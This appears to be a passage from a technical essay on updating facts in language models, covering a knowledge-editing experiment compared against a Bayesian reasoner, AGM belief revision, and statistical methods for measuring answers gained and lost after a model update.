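One remaining objection is that models may not have beliefs to revise. Hase and colleagues also see little reason why a few steps of next-token training should lead to anything like rational revision, since pretraining never required it. They mention one piece of counterevidence, which is that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable.

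### An edited model and an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues avoided the problem of unclear answers by building a small world in which they could calculate the right ones. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some depend on others, so that where people studied affected their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of slightly inconsistent sentences about this world and trained a model with 83 million weights on them from scratch.

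They compared the model with a Bayesian reasoner, which gives every claim a probability and revises it by the rules of probability. For a subject s and a relation r, such as a person's place of study, the reasoner counts how often the text gives each answer:

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_j (1 + n_j)}$$

Here n_o is the count for answer o, and the sum covers all possible answers. To use this formula, the tester must decide how much a revision should count. Suppose 30 French documents give the one-year rule, none gives the two-year rule, and no other answer is possible. The corrigendum would have to count as 588 ordinary documents to raise the probability of the two-year rule to 95%. Hase and colleagues gave each edit a weight of either 1,000 sentences or the smallest number that made the new answer at least 95% likely.

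For a fact that depends on the edited one, the reasoner averages over the possibilities. Suppose it is 95% sure that someone studied at school B and 5% sure that it was school A. If 10% of B's graduates and 80% of A's become architects, the probability that this person is an architect is

$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.135$$

The researchers edited the model with a very small LoRA, in which each added matrix has a single row or column. The table covers the edits that should also have changed the most likely answer to a second question about the same subject. It shows how often the model's answer matched the ideal reasoner's.

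| Question | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent kind of fact about another subject | 98 | 98 |

The correct answer changed and the model kept giving its old one, so the fall from 97% to 1% probably doesn't mean that the model forgot anything. In one case, the edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new place of study, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new place of study but did not infer the new occupation.

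These edits would have passed a conventional test, because the model got the edited facts right and its answers on other subjects barely changed. But the model was tiny and handled simple logic badly even before the edits. Hase and colleagues say that a larger one might do better. They also tried only one editing method, and used bare facts instead of documents that spell out the consequences.

### Why logic does not fix a unique answer

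Philosophers and computer scientists were studying how a rational reasoner should revise beliefs long before language models existed. The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously worked on changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

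AGM treats a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, together with everything that follows from them. To revise K with a new sentence p, the reasoner first removes enough to stop K from implying the opposite of p, then adds p:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The revised beliefs must include p and be consistent, unless p contradicts itself. The reasoner should give up as few old beliefs as possible, and keep them all if p contradicts none of them. Applied to the directive, these rules require a model to accept the two-year minimum, drop the one-year minimum and keep the 48-hour average.

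They often leave a choice, however. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's belief about Ms Smith doesn't depend on what her party does, while Bob holds his because he thinks she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to.

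AGM accounts for such differences with a selection function, a rule for choosing which old beliefs to keep. The theory requires such a rule but doesn't specify which one. One proposal is to keep the beliefs that explain the most, such as natural laws, and give up isolated facts first.

The same problem arises if a model answers that a certain haulage firm deletes its records after one year. The model should change this answer after the correction if it based the answer only on the legal minimum, but has no reason to if it learned the answer from the firm's website. A tester can't tell which is the case from the answer alone.

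Under one disputed AGM rule for retractions, removing a belief and then restoring it should bring back everything lost along the way. But suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book was a novel. If a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, the reader shouldn't go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter. Similarly, a later study that confirms part of a retracted paper shouldn't restore the rest of it.

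Some later theories let a reasoner reject new information that isn't credible, or accept only part of it. A developer makes a similar choice when deciding which documents to train on. AGM also has no explicit representation of time, so the tester has to add any requirement that the model remember what the French text once said.

### Before training on the corrected directive

For the directive, the specification can be a list of questions with the answers that the developer wants after the update.

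| What it tests | Example | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | How long must employers keep working-time records? | At least two years |
| Other wordings and languages | Is it enough to keep them for one year? | No |
| Consequences | May a haulier delete records for a period that ended eighteen months ago? | No |
| History | What minimum did the French text printed on 23 March 2002 give? | One year |
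| Connected facts | Over what period may employers average the 48-hour week? | Four months |
| Unrelated facts | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot |
| General skills | Exam questions, reasoning, coding | No worse than before, within a margin set in advance |

The developer should first ask the unchanged model all of these questions, several times each, and save its answers and the probabilities it assigns to "un" and "deux". If the model already gives the two-year rule however the question is worded, the update would add little and may not be worth the risk.

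The next step is to repeat the questions with the corrigendum in context. If the model still tells the haulier to delete the records, it can't apply the rule even when given the text, so the same mistake after training wouldn't show that training had failed to teach the rule.

The developer should then search for old copies, such as French documents with "au moins un an", in the update, any replay material and, where possible, the original training data. They can remove the copies in the update and the replay material, but can only count the ones the model has already learned from.

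A person should also decide whether the new document corrects, amends or merely disagrees with the old one, because a classifier like the one built for GPT-2 can only flag the contradiction.

The last step before training is to look for facts the update might damage and add questions about them. The popularity of an answer, the similarity of two facts' gradients and the probability of the new word can all help identify these facts, and records of earlier updates may help too. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) finetuned a model on one corrected error at a time and recorded which previously correct answers each fix broke. They then trained a second model to predict which answers would break after fixes it hadn't seen.

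Their later work, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), arranged such records in a table with a row for each new task and a column for each old example. A few simple patterns accounted for much of the table. The researchers used these patterns to forecast which examples were at risk, and replaying those examples more often reduced forgetting. The approach needs a history of finetuning runs, which a developer making a first correction won't have.

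The test set should include both the flagged facts and a random sample, with results reported separately for each. Testing only the flagged facts would exaggerate the general flip rate, and a random sample alone could easily miss damage concentrated in a few places.

### Counting gains and losses after training

After training, the developer puts the same questions to the new model and records whether each response gives the new version, the old version, some third answer, or no answer (a refusal or "I don't know"). A model that declines to answer has lost some ability to answer questions, but it doesn't mislead users.

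A new release can raise average accuracy and still get some questions wrong that the previous release answered correctly, as happened with the updates on web pages. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy rose by 4 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but Qwen2.5 had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen3 answered "howler monkey".

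Item-by-item counts also make the average itself more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that testers comparing two models on the same questions calculate the difference for each question and then the uncertainty of those differences. If g answers out of n go from wrong to right and l go from right to wrong, the net change is (g − l)/n, and its standard error is approximately

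$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(g + l) - \frac{(g - l)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right before each of two possible updates, and 810 right after either.

| | Gained | Lost | Net change | Standard error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 30 | 20 | +1.0 point | 0.7 points | 2.5% |
| Update B | 160 | 150 | +1.0 point | 1.8 points | 19% |

Someone who saw only the two averages would have to assume an error of about 1.8 points in both cases, and could not know that update B made almost a fifth of the correct answers wrong.

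The developer should save these questions and run them again after every later round of training. Qwen3-4B's recall of an invented fact depended mostly on the text it trained on afterwards, so passing the test on the day of the update is weak evidence that the model will still pass a month later.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose 300 unrelated answers were correct before the update and all of them are still correct. The true flip rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

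$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Answers checked, with no flips | Highest flip rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 answers has flipped, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Even a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 new errors among a million facts. The limit also applies only to the kind of fact the tester sampled, so 300 questions about novelists can't be used to estimate the error rate for chemistry.

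The questions have to be independent. If the 300 questions are 30 facts, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 30 independent questions and the limit is 9.5%. In practice, the wordings agree only partly. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the versions of each problem as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

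*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

Some answers change between right and wrong without any update, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across a set of questions, and it answers each question twice, about a third of the answers that were right the first time will be wrong the second time.

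To reduce noise from random sampling, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer where possible, and otherwise asking each question several times. If the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, asking four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Turning off the randomness is not a good remedy, because a question the model would otherwise get right 51% of the time then counts as always right, and a shift to 49% counts as a change from right to wrong.

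To find out what caused a flip, the developer needs several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| The unchanged model, asked again | Randomness in the answers |
| The unchanged model, with the corrigendum in context | Whether the model can apply the correction at all |
| A model trained on a similar document that contradicts nothing | Damage that any training of this size would do |
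| The same update, repeated with the documents in a different order | Luck in a single training run |

For the third comparison, the developer could use a notice that matches the correction in length and style but gives the record-keeping period in a law too recent for the model to have learned. If 3% of unrelated answers flip after the correction and 2% flip after this notice, contradiction accounts for at most one percentage point.

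Establishing such a small difference takes many questions. With 300 questions for each model, and ignoring the extra precision from pairing them, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 3.5 points. With 3,000, it runs from about 0.2 to 1.8. A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore sets in advance how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. A developer who will tolerate one point of extra damage should require the whole interval to lie below one point, which neither of these intervals does.

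### What developers publish

Developers publish some comparisons of factual accuracy between model versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 made up slightly more factual claims than Opus 4.8, despite higher overall accuracy. OpenAI maintains a web page of its models' hallucination rates, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

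These figures are more useful than a single accuracy score because they separate wrong answers from refusals. But they are still totals, so they don't show whether an increase in wrong answers came entirely from questions the older model declined or partly from questions it got right. Sheng and Lu write that people judge new releases almost entirely by average accuracy.

A developer could publish the number of answers gained and lost without revealing the questions. But these counts would not show the effect of a particular revision, since a new release usually differs from the previous one in much more than a few revised facts.

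### Forecasts that still need testing

A reliable forecast of which answers will flip would let a developer protect them before training. The existing measures have had only limited tests.

| Measure available before the update | Models tested | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for contradictions | GPT-2 | Short sentences, many of them invented |
| Probability of the new word | PaLM 2, Gemma 2B, Llama 7B | Generated texts, one at a time |
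| Similarity of gradients | GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and others up to 8 billion weights | Knowledge edits, many of them invented |
| Similarity of internal states | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B | Knowledge edits |
| Popularity of the answer | Four models of 2 to 31 billion weights | Invented changes, trained with LoRA |
| The old model's confidence | Pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion weights | Real new releases |

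Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the popularity measure, acknowledge that their results may not hold for training that changes all the weights or for longer series of updates.

Only the last measure in the table has been tested on real updates, and it worked on some tasks and not others. Sheng and Lu scored it by the chance that a flipped answer had lower confidence than one that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across five updates within the same model family, it scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but 0.44 to 0.64 on a set of coding tasks.

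Signals that also use the new model sometimes did better, but none was best across tasks and updates. In multiple-choice tests, the new model's confidence predicted flips well only when the researchers knew which answers the old model had got right. Without that knowledge, its score for predicting flips on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. These results also don't show whether confidence would predict the damage from a particular revision.

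An experiment on real revisions in a large model could test all of these measures together:

1. Choose an open model with more than 100 billion weights, preferably one with public training data, so that the researchers can count old copies.
2. Collect 200 real revisions whose old versions the model gives correctly. Most could be changes published after its training data ends, an approach that Hase and colleagues suggest. They doubt that recent news is representative of older misunderstandings, so the set should also include long-standing errors, such as those that EU corrigenda fix. For those, "correctly" means in agreement with the old text.
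3. For each revision, write two companion documents of the same length and style. One adds a fact that contradicts nothing, and the other makes an invented change to a similar fact.
4. Before any training, use every measure to rank the same 10,000 test questions by risk, and publish the rankings.
5. Train a separate LoRA on each document, with three runs of each. Then train all the weights on the 200 real revisions together, once with replay and once without.
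6. Count the flips, and check whether each measure improves on a forecast based only on the old model's confidence. Sheng and Lu used a similar test, with the new model's confidence as the starting point.

If an update flips 2% of 10,000 correct answers, there are 200 flips to predict. A measure with no predictive value would place about 20 of them among the 1,000 questions it ranks most at risk, and rarely more than 30 by chance. A measure that placed 60 there would be useful, because a developer could concentrate replay or a drift penalty on those questions.

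Developers could also use the companion documents to make two comparisons. If invented changes do more damage than real ones of the same form, most published experiments overstate the risk of a true revision. If the additions do as much damage as the revisions, developers should worry less about contradiction and more about how they train the model.

Training the separate LoRAs would take 1,800 runs, which is a lot of compute for a model of this size. A pilot with 30 revisions would take 270 runs and could show whether any of the measures is worth testing in full.
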